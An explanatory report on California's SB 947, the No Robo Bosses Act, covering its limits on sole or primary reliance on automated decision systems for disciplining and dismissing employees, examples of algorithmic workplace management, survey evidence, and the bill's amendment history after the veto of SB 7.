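# California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) and its limits on automated discipline and dismissal

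## What SB 947 requires and when it applies

Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, is a California law that forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system (ADS) when disciplining or dismissing employees. An employer that relies primarily on an ADS must have a human corroborate the decision and must give the employee a written notice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and the Secretary of State entered it the same day as Chapter 859 of that year's statutes. It adds a new Part 5.5.5, sections 1520 to 1526.7, to the California Labor Code.

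The new part becomes operative on 1 July 2027. Most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a legislative-tracking page that reproduces the enacted text. A bill may set its own date, however, and this one gives employers six more months. An employer that fires someone on a software score alone in March 2027 therefore does not breach SB 947, though it may breach other rules. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employment-law firm's guide to the bill, cites the California Civil Rights Council's anti-discrimination regulations on these systems, which have applied since 1 October 2025.

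State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote the bill after Newsom vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in 2025. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 10 the next day (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day as three other workplace AI laws (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). SB 951 adds information about AI to the advance notices that employers must give before certain mass layoffs, AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, and AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Of the four,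 only SB 947 governs how an employer decides to discipline or dismiss an individual worker. No other US state bans relying solely on an ADS for these decisions, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, by three DLA Piper lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), although some state rules place duties on employers that rely primarily on one.

### An automated decision system at work

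An ADS takes in data about people and produces a simpler output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces a person's judgment. In its analysis *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two commercial examples taken from the UC Berkeley Labor Center. Centrical collects real-time data on workers' task completion, accuracy, training progress and sales, and produces rankings and dashboards for managers. WorkTime monitors what office workers do on their computers and ranks them by productivity and distraction.

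Suppose a call centre with 200 agents uses a tool that records how long each agent spends on a call, how often the same customer has to ring back, and what rating the customer leaves. Every Friday it combines these figures into a score out of 100, ranks the agents, and marks the bottom ten "recommend dismissal". The score, rank and recommendation are all ADS output. The tool doesn't need a chatbot or advanced AI to be covered, since the statute also covers systems that come from statistical modelling or data analytics. A database that only stores call times, without scoring them, falls outside the definition.

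The employer's duties depend on how it uses the ten names. If the list goes straight to payroll and ten people lose their jobs without anyone reviewing their cases, the employer has relied solely on the system, which is unlawful from July 2027. If a manager treats the list as the main ground for dismissal but first listens to the agents' recorded calls, the employer has relied on it primarily, which the law permits on conditions. If a manager has spent two months dealing with complaints about an agent, has almost decided to dismiss him, and glances at the score on the last day, the employer can argue that it relied on the tool neither solely nor primarily. In that case, it does not have to corroborate the score or give notice. SB 947 defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so many real decisions will be harder to classify than these.

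### The duties in the order an employer meets them

Three bans apply whenever an employer uses an ADS, whether or not anyone's job is at stake. The employer may not use the system to violate or prevent compliance with labor, safety, employment or civil rights law. It may not use the system to infer an employee's protected status, such as a call-centre agent's disability or religion. And it may not use the system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". A tool that picked out the agents most likely to file a wage claim, so that the company could cut their shifts first, would clearly violate this last ban, which Tobey and colleagues describe as unique and broadly worded.

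The ban on relying solely on software applies when an employer moves to discipline or dismiss someone. CDF Labor Law notes that it covers public and private employers of any size. The statute sets no minimum severity for discipline, so a written warning that the software issues by itself probably breaks the rule, as an automatic dismissal does.

An employer that relies primarily on ADS output must next direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data that the system collected or used, or other relevant information such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work product, peer reviews, and witness interviews, which may include relevant online customer reviews. For the call-centre agent, the reviewer could check a sample of recordings and read the supervisor's last two appraisals, and might find that the tool counted an afternoon of dropped calls during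 a network failure against the agent. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use that output to make the decision. The employer may still dismiss the agent on grounds that do not come from the tool.

If the decision stands, the employer must give the employee a written "postuse notice" when it informs them of the decision. The notice must be a separate document, written plainly in the language the employer routinely uses with its staff, and can be sent by email or as a link. It must state that the employer primarily relied on an ADS and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact for questions, mention the employee's right to a description of their data, and state that the employer may not retaliate. SB 947 requires no notice before a system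 goes into use, so under this law alone, an agent could work under the scoring tool for years and first learn of it from the employer on the day of dismissal.

The employer must give an employee "a meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used, but only if the employee asks. The employer must anonymise any personal information about customers and co-workers in it. SB 947 does not entitle the agent to the raw call logs.

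An employer may not fire, threaten to fire, demote, suspend or otherwise retaliate against an employee for using these rights, complaining to the state, or cooperating in an investigation. This protection will matter most to employees who received a warning and still work there.

### At-will employment and the Labor Commissioner

Without SB 947, most California employers could dismiss the same call-centre agent with no review. Section 2922 of the Labor Code (reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024) allows either side to end a job of no fixed length by notifying the other, which is known as at-will employment. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained that either party may end such a job at any time, for any reason or none, and that notice is the only procedure the statute requires.

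That case shows how strong the presumption is. Guz had worked for Bechtel for more than 20 years, with raises, promotions and good reviews, when the company eliminated his unit. He argued that this record amounted to an unspoken contract that Bechtel would dismiss him only for good cause. The court held that long and successful service cannot create such a contract by itself. But it accepted that an employer and employee may agree to limits on dismissal, expressly or through their conduct, and it found enough evidence for a trial on whether Bechtel's written personnel documents had set such limits.

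Employers also may not dismiss someone for an unlawful reason. *Wrongful Termination*, Legal Aid at Work's guide for employees, lists many such reasons, including race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics, medical leave, a complaint about wages or safety, a workers' compensation claim, and union activity. Union contracts usually require a good reason for dismissal. Outside these exceptions, according to the guide, an employer can in many situations fire someone for a false or unfair reason.

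A wrong score alone has not been a ground for challenging a dismissal. If the tool confuses two agents with similar names and the employer fires the better one, she generally has no claim unless a contract protects her or the error conceals something like discrimination. SB 947 adds a procedure for dismissals that depend mainly on software and leaves the rest of at-will employment unchanged. It requires a human check and a notice when a manager fires an agent mainly because of a score, but no corroboration or explanation when the manager acts on a hunch. The difference is a little odd, and the argument for it may not persuade an employee who has just lost her job, but it can be defended because a single faulty system can misjudge hundreds of people at once, unlike one manager's hunch.

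Enforcement falls first to the Labor Commissioner, whom the governor appoints to head the state's Division of Labor Standards Enforcement. The division is part of the Department of Industrial Relations, one of the bodies that administer the Labor Code, according to SHRM's *California Managing Involuntary Employment Termination*. Its staff hold conferences and hearings on unpaid wage claims, investigate retaliation complaints, and take civil cases to court, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *About DLSE*. Under SB 947, the Commissioner may investigate a complaint, order temporary relief during the investigation, issue a citation or file a civil action. A violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The state attorney general and local prosecutors may also bring cases. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney confirmed that the bill gives employees no private right of action,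 meaning they can't sue under it themselves, so the agent would need to complain to a public agency.

### What the law leaves alone

SB 947 does not ban automated decision systems. McNerney made this point in a statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describing the bill as guardrails to keep a human in the loop. A call centre may still score its agents, show the ranking on a screen in the break room, and send low scorers to coaching.

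The law also does not require good cause for dismissal or set a standard for how poor an employee's work must be before the employer may act on it. If a reviewer correctly confirms that an agent's calls run twelve seconds longer than average, the employer can dismiss the agent for that. Human review protects employees against inaccurate output, but it protects them much less against output that is accurate but trivial, or against a harsh employer.

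The corroboration and notice duties apply only to disciplinary and termination decisions, not to hiring, pay or scheduling. The committee's examples include Harver, which scores job candidates and lets employers set a cut-off, and Amadeus HoTSOS, which sends hotel housekeepers their next task and reorders the list as guests check in. Under SB 947, an employer could use either one without human review. The general bans still apply to such tools, and an employer that used a scheduling system to get around the overtime rules would violate the first ban. Some cases are uncertain because the statute does not define "disciplinary". If the call centre's software cuts an agent's hours because her score fell, she and the company may disagree about whether that is discipline or scheduling.

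### Summaries that describe earlier drafts

Many published accounts of SB 947 describe versions that the Legislature later changed, so it is safer to check any claim about the law against the chaptered text. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) dates from February and covers the bill as Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced it. McNerney's office issued *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) when the Senate first passed the bill. It describes a requirement of "independent verification" and a ban on systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, neither of which is in the final law. The legislative committee's analysis, written for a June hearing, also describes duties that later amendments removed or softened.

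The successive digests on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 947* (2026), show how the bill changed. Legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages. They later replaced "worker" with "employee" in the main duties, removed deactivation (cutting off a platform worker's access to the app they get work through), and reduced a right to a copy of twelve months of data to a right to a description.

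Some accounts published after the signing are also wrong. GovBuddy's summary above the enacted text mentions workers' consent, deactivation and lawsuits by workers, but the law's duties and remedies for employees include none of these. The Associated Press story *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News, described a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. It left out the word "solely", which wrongly implies that the law bans most of what it permits. *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), which Employment Practices Solutions published four weeks after the signing, told employers that the human reviewer must use information from outside the system, but Section 1522 allows the reviewer to use the system's own data.

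## How employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers

Employers can already buy software for every step in the call-centre example. The software usually starts by collecting data on a worker, then turns the data into a score or rank, compares the result with a threshold, and sends an alert or recommendation if the worker doesn't meet it. A manager then acts on the alert, or the software issues the sanction itself. Mistakes can occur at any of these steps, but SB 947 requires human review only at the last one.

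### From monitoring to sanction

Employers can collect very detailed data about workers. In its April 2026 analysis of SB 947, the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement took several examples from a 2021 UC Berkeley Labor Center study. The grocery platform Instacart measures how fast workers fill shopping lists. Call-centre software analyses conversations and prompts agents to sound more empathetic or confident. Programs on remote workers' computers track keystrokes. Employers also combine data from workplace systems with data from personal devices, according to UC Riverside's Inland Empire Labor and Community Center.

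Products such as Centrical and WorkTime then score workers. Someone has to choose what the score counts, and that choice can go badly wrong for work that leaves few digital traces. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) summarised a 2022 New York Times investigation whose examples included a therapist, a research analyst and a hospice chaplain. Workers told the newspaper that constant monitoring had measured their work inaccurately and led to bad evaluations, and that they had changed how they worked to suit the software. Tung and colleagues wrote for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for stronger worker protections, so their selection of cases leans one way. Still, a score that counts visits could make a chaplain who spends an hour with one dying patient look idle beside a colleague who makes six short visits.

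An employer can set the threshold as a fixed figure, such as 30 idle minutes a shift, or as a place in a ranking. Tung and colleagues describe "stacked ranking", in which software compares workers with each other in real time and flags those at the bottom for discipline. Someone always ranks last, even if the whole team works well. Workers also cannot know in advance what pace will be enough, because that depends on how fast their colleagues work.

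The software often sends managers fairly mild messages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that ranking tools commonly produce coaching prompts and suggested interventions. Trackforce, another example the committee took from the Berkeley Labor Center, assigns patrols and alarm responses to security guards, checks that they finish their tasks in order, and alerts supervisors to delays. A guard who stops to help an injured visitor might show up as late. The alert leads to discipline only if the employer has a policy, written or not, of giving a warning after a certain number of delays.

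Some products flag people who have done nothing wrong. Perceptryx uses employee surveys and personnel data to compute a "Union Vulnerability Index" for groups of workers or whole locations. According to the committee's analysis, *SB 7* (2025), the unions that sponsored the bill said that Teramind offers employers algorithms that use a worker's debts or spending habits to judge whether he is likely to commit fraud. The unions are critics of the company, but if their description is accurate, a worker could come under suspicion at work because he has fallen behind on a loan.

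Human involvement in the final step of discipline varies. In the most automated version, which the Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* describes, the system adds up a worker's idle seconds, writes a warning once there are enough, and later writes another. Perhaps more often, a supervisor opens a list of flagged names and signs the paperwork the software has prepared. Employers have a reasonable argument for keeping this step quick. Business groups opposing SB 7 said that automated systems can detect safety violations, and that it would be cumbersome to corroborate each one independently before disciplining anyone. The sponsors replied that a keystroke tracker can show a missed quota without showing that the worker had an emergency. The strength of each argument depends on the data, since a forklift's speed sensor leaves much less to interpret than a keystroke count does.

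### Amazon's warehouses

In the best-known case, an attorney for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints of unfair labor practices, that the company had fired "hundreds" of employees at one facility between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas. Her letter of 4 September 2018 answered a complaint by a dismissed worker. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system* (Lecher, 2019), published in The Verge, reported the letter and described a heavily automated process of tracking and termination. The facility was a warehouse in Baltimore, and Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there, roughly 10% of the warehouse's workforce, according to CBS News.

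Amazon then said its lawyer had been wrong to tell the board that it fired people automatically, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. The lawyer's letter also confirmed that Amazon monitored "time off task" and that an automated system triggered warnings for low productivity and unexplained absences. The case is good evidence of automated warnings and of mass dismissals for low productivity, but it doesn't show whether a person decided each dismissal. Had the dismissals happened in California after July 2027, the distinction between sole and primary reliance would depend on whether a person had decided each one.

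California has since regulated warehouse quotas. AB 701, enacted in 2021, requires warehouse employers to give employees a written description of each quota and of any discipline for missing it. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the law also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety rules, and employers may not punish anyone for missing such a quota. SHRM's *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law* reports that the Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for $5.9 million in 2024 over two warehouses in Riverside and San Bernardino counties, and that Amazon appealed. The state accused Amazon of using undisclosed quotas, according to Fortune's *California fines Amazon $5.9 million* (2024). The Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, objected in particular to a system that evaluated workers against their peers,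 which she called exactly the kind that the law was meant to prevent. A quota is harder to disclose in writing when it depends on how fast other employees work.

The practice continued after the publicity of 2019. In December 2024, the US Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor matters, published an investigation concluding that Amazon tracked warehouse workers daily and disciplined them for moving too slowly.

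California's quotas law covers warehouses but not call centres or delivery vans. Annette Bernhardt, who directs the Berkeley Labor Center's technology programme, says in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Her claim is too sweeping for the state's warehouses because the quotas law applies there.

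### Vans, door passes and apps

The delivery-van case is smaller and involves a different kind of error. An employer fitted its vans with AI cameras to judge how safely drivers drove. When another car cut a driver off, the system penalised the driver, and some drivers wrongly lost a bonus. The White House described the case in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the Assembly committee repeated it without naming the company. The camera may have recorded the event accurately, but the software wrongly attributed the fault to the van driver. A reviewer could have caught the mistake in seconds by watching the video, but not by looking only at the driver's score.

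The California Legislature adopted the Blueprint's principles in a 2023 resolution, but the resolution did not give drivers a right to have anyone watch the video. SB 947 might not help them much either, because a lost bonus looks more like a pay decision than discipline unless the employer presents it as a punishment.

The Senate committee used another case to illustrate the bill's purpose. In 2018 the BBC reported that an automated system had ended the employment of a man named Diallo. His door pass stopped working, his computer accounts closed one after another, and he was escorted from the building. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause. A previous manager, whom it had recently laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the system had processed his departure. Diallo returned, but he had missed three weeks' pay and found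 his colleagues distant, and he eventually moved to another job.

Diallo was dismissed without human judgment, but his case is a poor example of an automated decision system because nothing scored or classified him. A missing entry set off a series of automatic steps, and the definition the committee quoted excludes databases and tools for managing identity and access. An employer could repeat the mistake in 2027 and argue, with some force, that SB 947 did not cover it.

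App-based drivers and couriers face the most automated discipline. Tung and colleagues report that platforms score them on how quickly and how often they accept offers, including badly paid ones, and on unsubstantiated customer complaints. A low score can lead to deactivation, and many platforms give workers little chance to contest it. Dismissed Uber drivers have taken the issue to European courts. In California, the Legislature removed deactivation from SB 947's main duties before passing the bill, so it changed less for these workers than early accounts suggested.

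### The survey that supporters quote

These cases don't show how common the practice is. Citing a 2025 survey, the coalition supporting SB 947 told the Assembly committee that 60% of managers use AI to make critical decisions about workers, including raises, terminations and layoffs, and that 20% of those managers let AI make the final decision with no human input or oversight.

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a survey of 1,342 full-time US managers. Resume Builder, a résumé-writing website, commissioned it from the online polling platform Pollfish, which began the survey on 24 June 2025. Respondents had to be at least 25, hold an associate degree or higher, have a household income of at least $75,000, work at a company with more than 11 employees, and have people reporting to them. About 65% said they used AI at work. Of those,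 94% used it for decisions about their staff, or 61% of the whole sample.

The "20%" applies only to managers who use AI to manage people. Of these, 5% said they let it make decisions without human input all the time, 16% said often, and 24% said sometimes. The 21% who answered "all the time" or "often" are about 13% of everyone surveyed. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's phrase about no oversight. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) reported the 20% without saying how often those managers let AI decide without human input.

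Resume Builder's write-up does not give the full wording of its questions, which makes the answers hard to interpret. A manager who lets AI choose a new hire's training module could truthfully say that it makes decisions without her. Among managers who use AI for decisions about staff, 97% use it to create training materials and 88% to draft performance improvement plans, the formal documents that often come before a dismissal. Sixty-four percent said they use it to determine terminations, but "determine" could mean anything from obeying a recommendation to asking for help wording a letter.

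The survey's write-up mentions no margin of error and no weighting to match the national population of managers. The income and education rules would also exclude some supervisors in warehouses, shops and restaurants, where tracking is common. The company behind the survey sells help to job seekers and benefits from alarming headlines about managers, so its figures are usable but better ones are needed. The survey does make it hard to believe that managers rarely consult AI about dismissals, but it cannot show what share of managers do so, let alone what share of dismissals depend on it.

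Pollfish questioned 1,000 US managers in July 2026 for a sister survey, ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026). All worked at companies with more than 500 employees and already used AI for decisions about staff. Some 58% used AI to help decide firings, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Because the survey included only managers who already used AI for staff decisions, these figures don't show a rise from 2025.

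### Better surveys, which ask about other things

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) is based on a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD, which describes the results as representative, asked whether the managers' firms had any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported at least ten. The paper also found that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*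 (2025), by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD.

The 90% figure is solid, but it covers much more than automated discipline. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses software to draw up the weekly rota. The OECD included tools that don't use AI, which matters little here because SB 947 also covers data analytics. But it also included tools that collect data without processing it, which would fall outside the law's definition of an ADS. The closest match to SB 947 is tools to sanction poor performance. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had one, compared with 23% that had tools to reward good performance. The OECD's brief has no separate US figure for sanctioning tools. The US share is probably higher, since US firms use evaluation tools of every sort, but a firm could have ten of the 15 tools and still not have one for sanctioning poor performance.

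About 60% of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, and US managers commonly believed the tools reduced bias. But 28% of those using such tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not easily follow the software's logic, which would make it hard for them to corroborate a score.

Surveys of workers produce lower numbers than surveys of managers. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports the author's nationally representative 2024 survey of 1,273 workers, in which 69% described some electronic monitoring at work and 37% described monitoring of their productivity. It also cites the American Job Quality Survey, which Gallup and its partners ran in January and February 2025 with 18,429 adults. About 42% of employees in that survey said their employer used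 technology to monitor their performance at least a little, and 17% did not know. Part of the gap between managers and workers must come from differences in the questions, since a firm can own a tool but use it on only some of its staff. Workers may also be unaware of software that managers see every day.

*Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, provides the best evidence for California. It draws on a survey of 4,014 Californians, reached through a random sample of mobile phone numbers between November 2022 and May 2023. Some 38% of recent workers agreed that their employer kept track of how quickly they worked, which the researchers estimate represents about 7.2 million people. About 24% feared losing their job if they worked too slowly or took a break. The share reporting speed tracking was 49% in trade, transit and utilities and 59%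 in app-based work. In-person workers reported it more often than remote workers, 43% against 32%. The question about speed tracking did not mention software, so these figures may include workers whose supervisors tracked them manually.

Union contracts give some workers protection that SB 947 does not. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. Of these, 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, most often a requirement to notify workers. Nearly half did not know enough about their contract to answer. The industries with the most such provisions were not the ones where workers reported the most monitoring.

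### Managers who ask a chatbot

With a general-purpose chatbot, a supervisor can get advice on a dismissal in a single conversation. For example, she might type in three complaints about an agent, add that he has been late twice, and ask whether she should dismiss him. No system has monitored the agent over time, and no vendor has set a threshold. The chatbot has only the supervisor's account, so if she omits the network failure that caused two of the complaints, its answer won't reflect it. She may also reword the question until she gets the advice she wanted.

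Managers' use of chatbots may now be a common way for software to contribute to dismissals. In Resume Builder's survey, 53% of managers using AI named ChatGPT as their main tool, 29% named Microsoft's Copilot, 16% named Google's Gemini, and only 3% named anything else. The sample is weak, but the results suggest that a law written with productivity dashboards in mind will also raise questions about many private conversations between managers and chatbots. Whether a chatbot used this way meets the legal definition of an ADS depends on the statute's wording.

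Employers may find it harder to supervise managers' use of chatbots than a purchased scoring system. A company knows that it bought WorkTime, but it may not know that a supervisor consulted ChatGPT on her phone. Of the managers in Resume Builder's survey who used AI to manage people, 32% had received formal training in doing so ethically and 24% had received none. In the 2026 ResumeTemplates.com survey, 58% could not confirm that their company had tested the AI for bias.

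### The missing number

Nobody knows how many dismissals in California rest solely or primarily on an automated system. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng wrote in *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request* (2023) that the United States lacked comprehensive, reliable data even on which employers had adopted these technologies. The Census Bureau began asking businesses about advanced technology in 2018, but neither the 2018 nor the 2019 survey asked directly about monitoring or managing workers. The OECD has since provided some of the missing data on adoption, but only at the national level.

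Multiplying the existing figures together would not give a reliable statewide count. The 7.2 million Californians who say their employer tracks their speed include people who will never receive a warning, and Amazon's 300 dismissals in Baltimore were at one warehouse eight years ago. A useful survey would ask managers what output they saw about the last person they dismissed, when they saw it, and whether they would have done the same without it. Someone would still have to sort the answers into "solely", "primarily" and neither without a statutory definition. The postuse notices due from July 2027 will go to individual employees, so they will not by themselves produce a statewide count.

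## From the vetoed SB 7 to the signed SB 947

SB 947 was McNerney's second attempt. His first, SB 7, would have regulated much more of what employers do with automated systems, including how they assess job applicants. The Legislature passed it in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. Over the following year, legislators narrowed SB 947 until it dealt mainly with discipline and dismissal, and Newsom signed it.

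### What SB 7 would have required

SB 7 would have required employers to give written notice of an ADS before introducing it and again after using it. According to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, employers would have had to notify every worker and job applicant the system directly affected. The call centre would have had to tell all 200 agents about its scoring tool before the first Friday ranking. A company that ranked job candidates with a product such as Harver would have had to tell the candidates.

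SB 7 would also have covered independent contractors, such as drivers who get their work through an app, and barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or primary data for employment decisions. A company could have considered a driver's 4.6-star average when deciding whether to cut off his access to the app, but it would have had to rely mainly on other data.

SB 7 was closer on dismissals to the law that Newsom signed. It required employers to review other evidence only when they relied primarily on an automated system. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had also removed from the bill a complete ban on software that predicts workers' behaviour.

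### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom agreed with McNerney that unregulated systems can harm workers. But in his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, he objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He thought these notices would not address actual misuse.

He had a point, because if employers had to announce every scheduling tool and sales dashboard, workers might well stop reading the notices, including the one about a tool that picks people for dismissal. But an agent can't complain about a tool she has never heard of. Advance notice would have given her a chance to question the scoring before she lost her job.

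Newsom also found the restrictions on employers too broad, and gave the limit on customer ratings as his example. He wrote that it would take away a potentially valuable way of rewarding good employees, and that the Legislature should address specific unfair uses of reviews instead. Under SB 7, a restaurant could still have rewarded a popular waiter, but it would have had to rely mainly on something other than his customer ratings. That seems a real drawback when customers see far more of an employee's work than any supervisor does, but less of one when they mark a courier down for a traffic jam.

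Newsom gave another reason in his veto message. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, had just adopted regulations on automated decisions, and he expected them to help employees and contractors understand how such systems used their data. He wanted the state to assess how well the regulations worked before passing another law on discipline, termination and deactivation.

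### A successor that began broader than it ended

McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026. It dropped SB 7's notices before use and duties toward job applicants, which dealt with much of Newsom's first objection. It did little about his second objection, and again barred employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, a rule Newsom had singled out four months earlier.

In some respects the bill went further than SB 7. It required an independent investigation and a notice whenever an ADS output "assisted" a disciplinary decision. A manager who had almost decided to dismiss a worker, and then glanced at the worker's score, would have had to start an investigation. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the employers' coalition, complained that the duty would apply whether software informed 1% or 99% of a decision. The bill also restored the complete ban on predicting workers'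 behaviour.

Another clause restricted the use of individual workers' data to set pay. McNerney was thinking of gig companies such as ShiftKey, whose app nurses use to pick up shifts. He told the Senate labor committee that ShiftKey's software could analyze how often a nurse accepted shifts, how fast she replied and which offers she had ignored, and then offer the lowest wage she was likely to take. Opponents worried that the clause would also restrict ordinary bonuses for productive staff. The committee suggested that McNerney clarify it.

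The final version of SB 947 is therefore narrower than SB 7, but the first draft was not. Even in June, when the Assembly privacy committee called the bill significantly narrower, only three of the six differences it cited reduced what employers had to do. The other three added duties or spelled out coverage, for example by naming the California State University as an employer.

### What each amendment changed

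The table follows the successive texts on CalMatters' bill-tracking page. It leaves out minor changes of wording.

| Version (2026) | Added or changed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, introduced | Human investigation and notice when an ADS "assists" a decision; limits on ratings, prediction and pay-setting; lawsuits by workers | From SB 7: notice before use, duties toward applicants |
| 26 March | Longer list of public employers, including charter cities and transit districts | |
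| 22 April | Investigation and notice only when the employer "primarily relies" on an ADS | The "assist" trigger |
| 14 May | Ban on predictive behaviour analysis applies only if the employer intends to use it for an employment decision | Bans on identifying or profiling workers for exercising their rights |
| 4 June | $500 penalty applies "per violation" | |
| 16 June | | Limit on customer ratings; pay rule; private right of action |
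| 25 June | Exemption for certain federal aircraft, defence, space and security work | Broader exemption for federal contractors |
| 2 July | Ban on using an ADS to "predict or" punish the exercise of legal rights becomes "predict and" | |
| 21 August | Operative date of 1 July 2027; description of the employee's data; a rule on what employers must prove | Contractors; deactivation; predictive behaviour analysis; copy of 12 months of data; independent investigation |

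The 22 April amendment reduced employers' work the most, because the bill no longer required them to investigate every case in which a score played some part. The Senate made this change before the bill went to the Assembly, but the Senate's floor analysis of 30 August listed the move away from "assist" among the Assembly's amendments. The Assembly removed only a leftover use of the word in the notice.

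The introduced bill banned predictive behaviour analysis, which it defined to include any system that inferred a worker's personality or emotional state. In May the Senate limited the definition to systems that predict or modify behaviour, beliefs or intentions, and applied the ban only to analysis meant for an employment decision. In August the Assembly deleted the ban. The case for keeping some version of it was fairly strong. The Assembly privacy committee cited a 2023 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who examined 47 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, in fields from criminal justice to the workplace. They concluded that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits. But a ban would also have had drawbacks. The employers' coalition pointed out that banks use predictive software to detect fraud, and that the same software can catch dishonest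 staff.

The change to the federal exemption, by contrast, made the bill stricter. Both SB 7 and the early drafts of SB 947 allowed any employer to comply with regulatory or contractual requirements when supplying the federal government. McNerney had meant this for systems with national security implications, such as those involved in operating aircraft. At the hearing on 23 June, the Assembly privacy committee noted that the wording also covered many other kinds of work. A caterer running a federal canteen, for instance, might have tried to use it. McNerney agreed to borrow narrower wording from AB 1883, the workplace surveillance bill.

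The amendments of 21 August changed the bill more than any others. They came after the last committee vote and nine days before the Assembly's final vote. The Senate's floor analysis of 30 August still quoted McNerney's description of the text before those amendments.

Most of the August changes helped employers, but some helped workers. Under one new clause, once someone shows that an employer used an ADS for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Another clause prevents employers from substituting the SB 947 notice for the separate written descriptions of warehouse quotas.

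### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 947 on 19 May by 29 votes to 9. That version still covered contractors and let workers sue. The Assembly passed the narrower text by 53 to 14 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 28 to 10 on 31 August.

The cuts therefore won no extra votes in the Senate, where the bill had slightly less support at the end than in May. They may have mattered more in the Assembly, which never held a floor vote on the broader version. But the Legislature had also passed SB 7, and Newsom vetoed it, so McNerney needed a text that Newsom would sign.

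### The case for the bill

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued that employers were letting machines make decisions about people's livelihoods without supervision. In its letter to the Senate labor committee, the federation accepted that software can make workplaces more productive. It asked that a person check for mistakes and abuse before the employer acts, but did not ask the state to ban the machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness, also supported the bill. By late August it had about 40 registered supporters, most of them labor organizations.

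The federation cited examples from app-based work. Amazon Flex drivers deliver parcels as independent contractors and sign up for shifts in an app. According to the federation's letter, the app tracks their delivery times and penalises delays even when the cause is a traffic jam or a locked gate. Repeated lateness can lead to automatic deactivation, often with little chance of appeal. The federation also said that nurses on ShiftKey received different pay for the same qualifications and could rarely speak to anyone about it.

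These examples illustrate the problem well, but the final law would not address them. Legislators removed the pay rule in June and the coverage of contractors and deactivation in August. An analysis for the Assembly's vote on the final text, which CalMatters' page also reproduces, listed three cases from McNerney. One concerned ShiftKey. Another involved an Uber Eats courier who was suspended after the company's facial recognition software failed to recognize him and who later obtained a settlement. The last appears to be the Diallo case, in which a computer system processed a man's departure because a contract renewal was missing. The text before the Assembly did not clearly cover any of the three.

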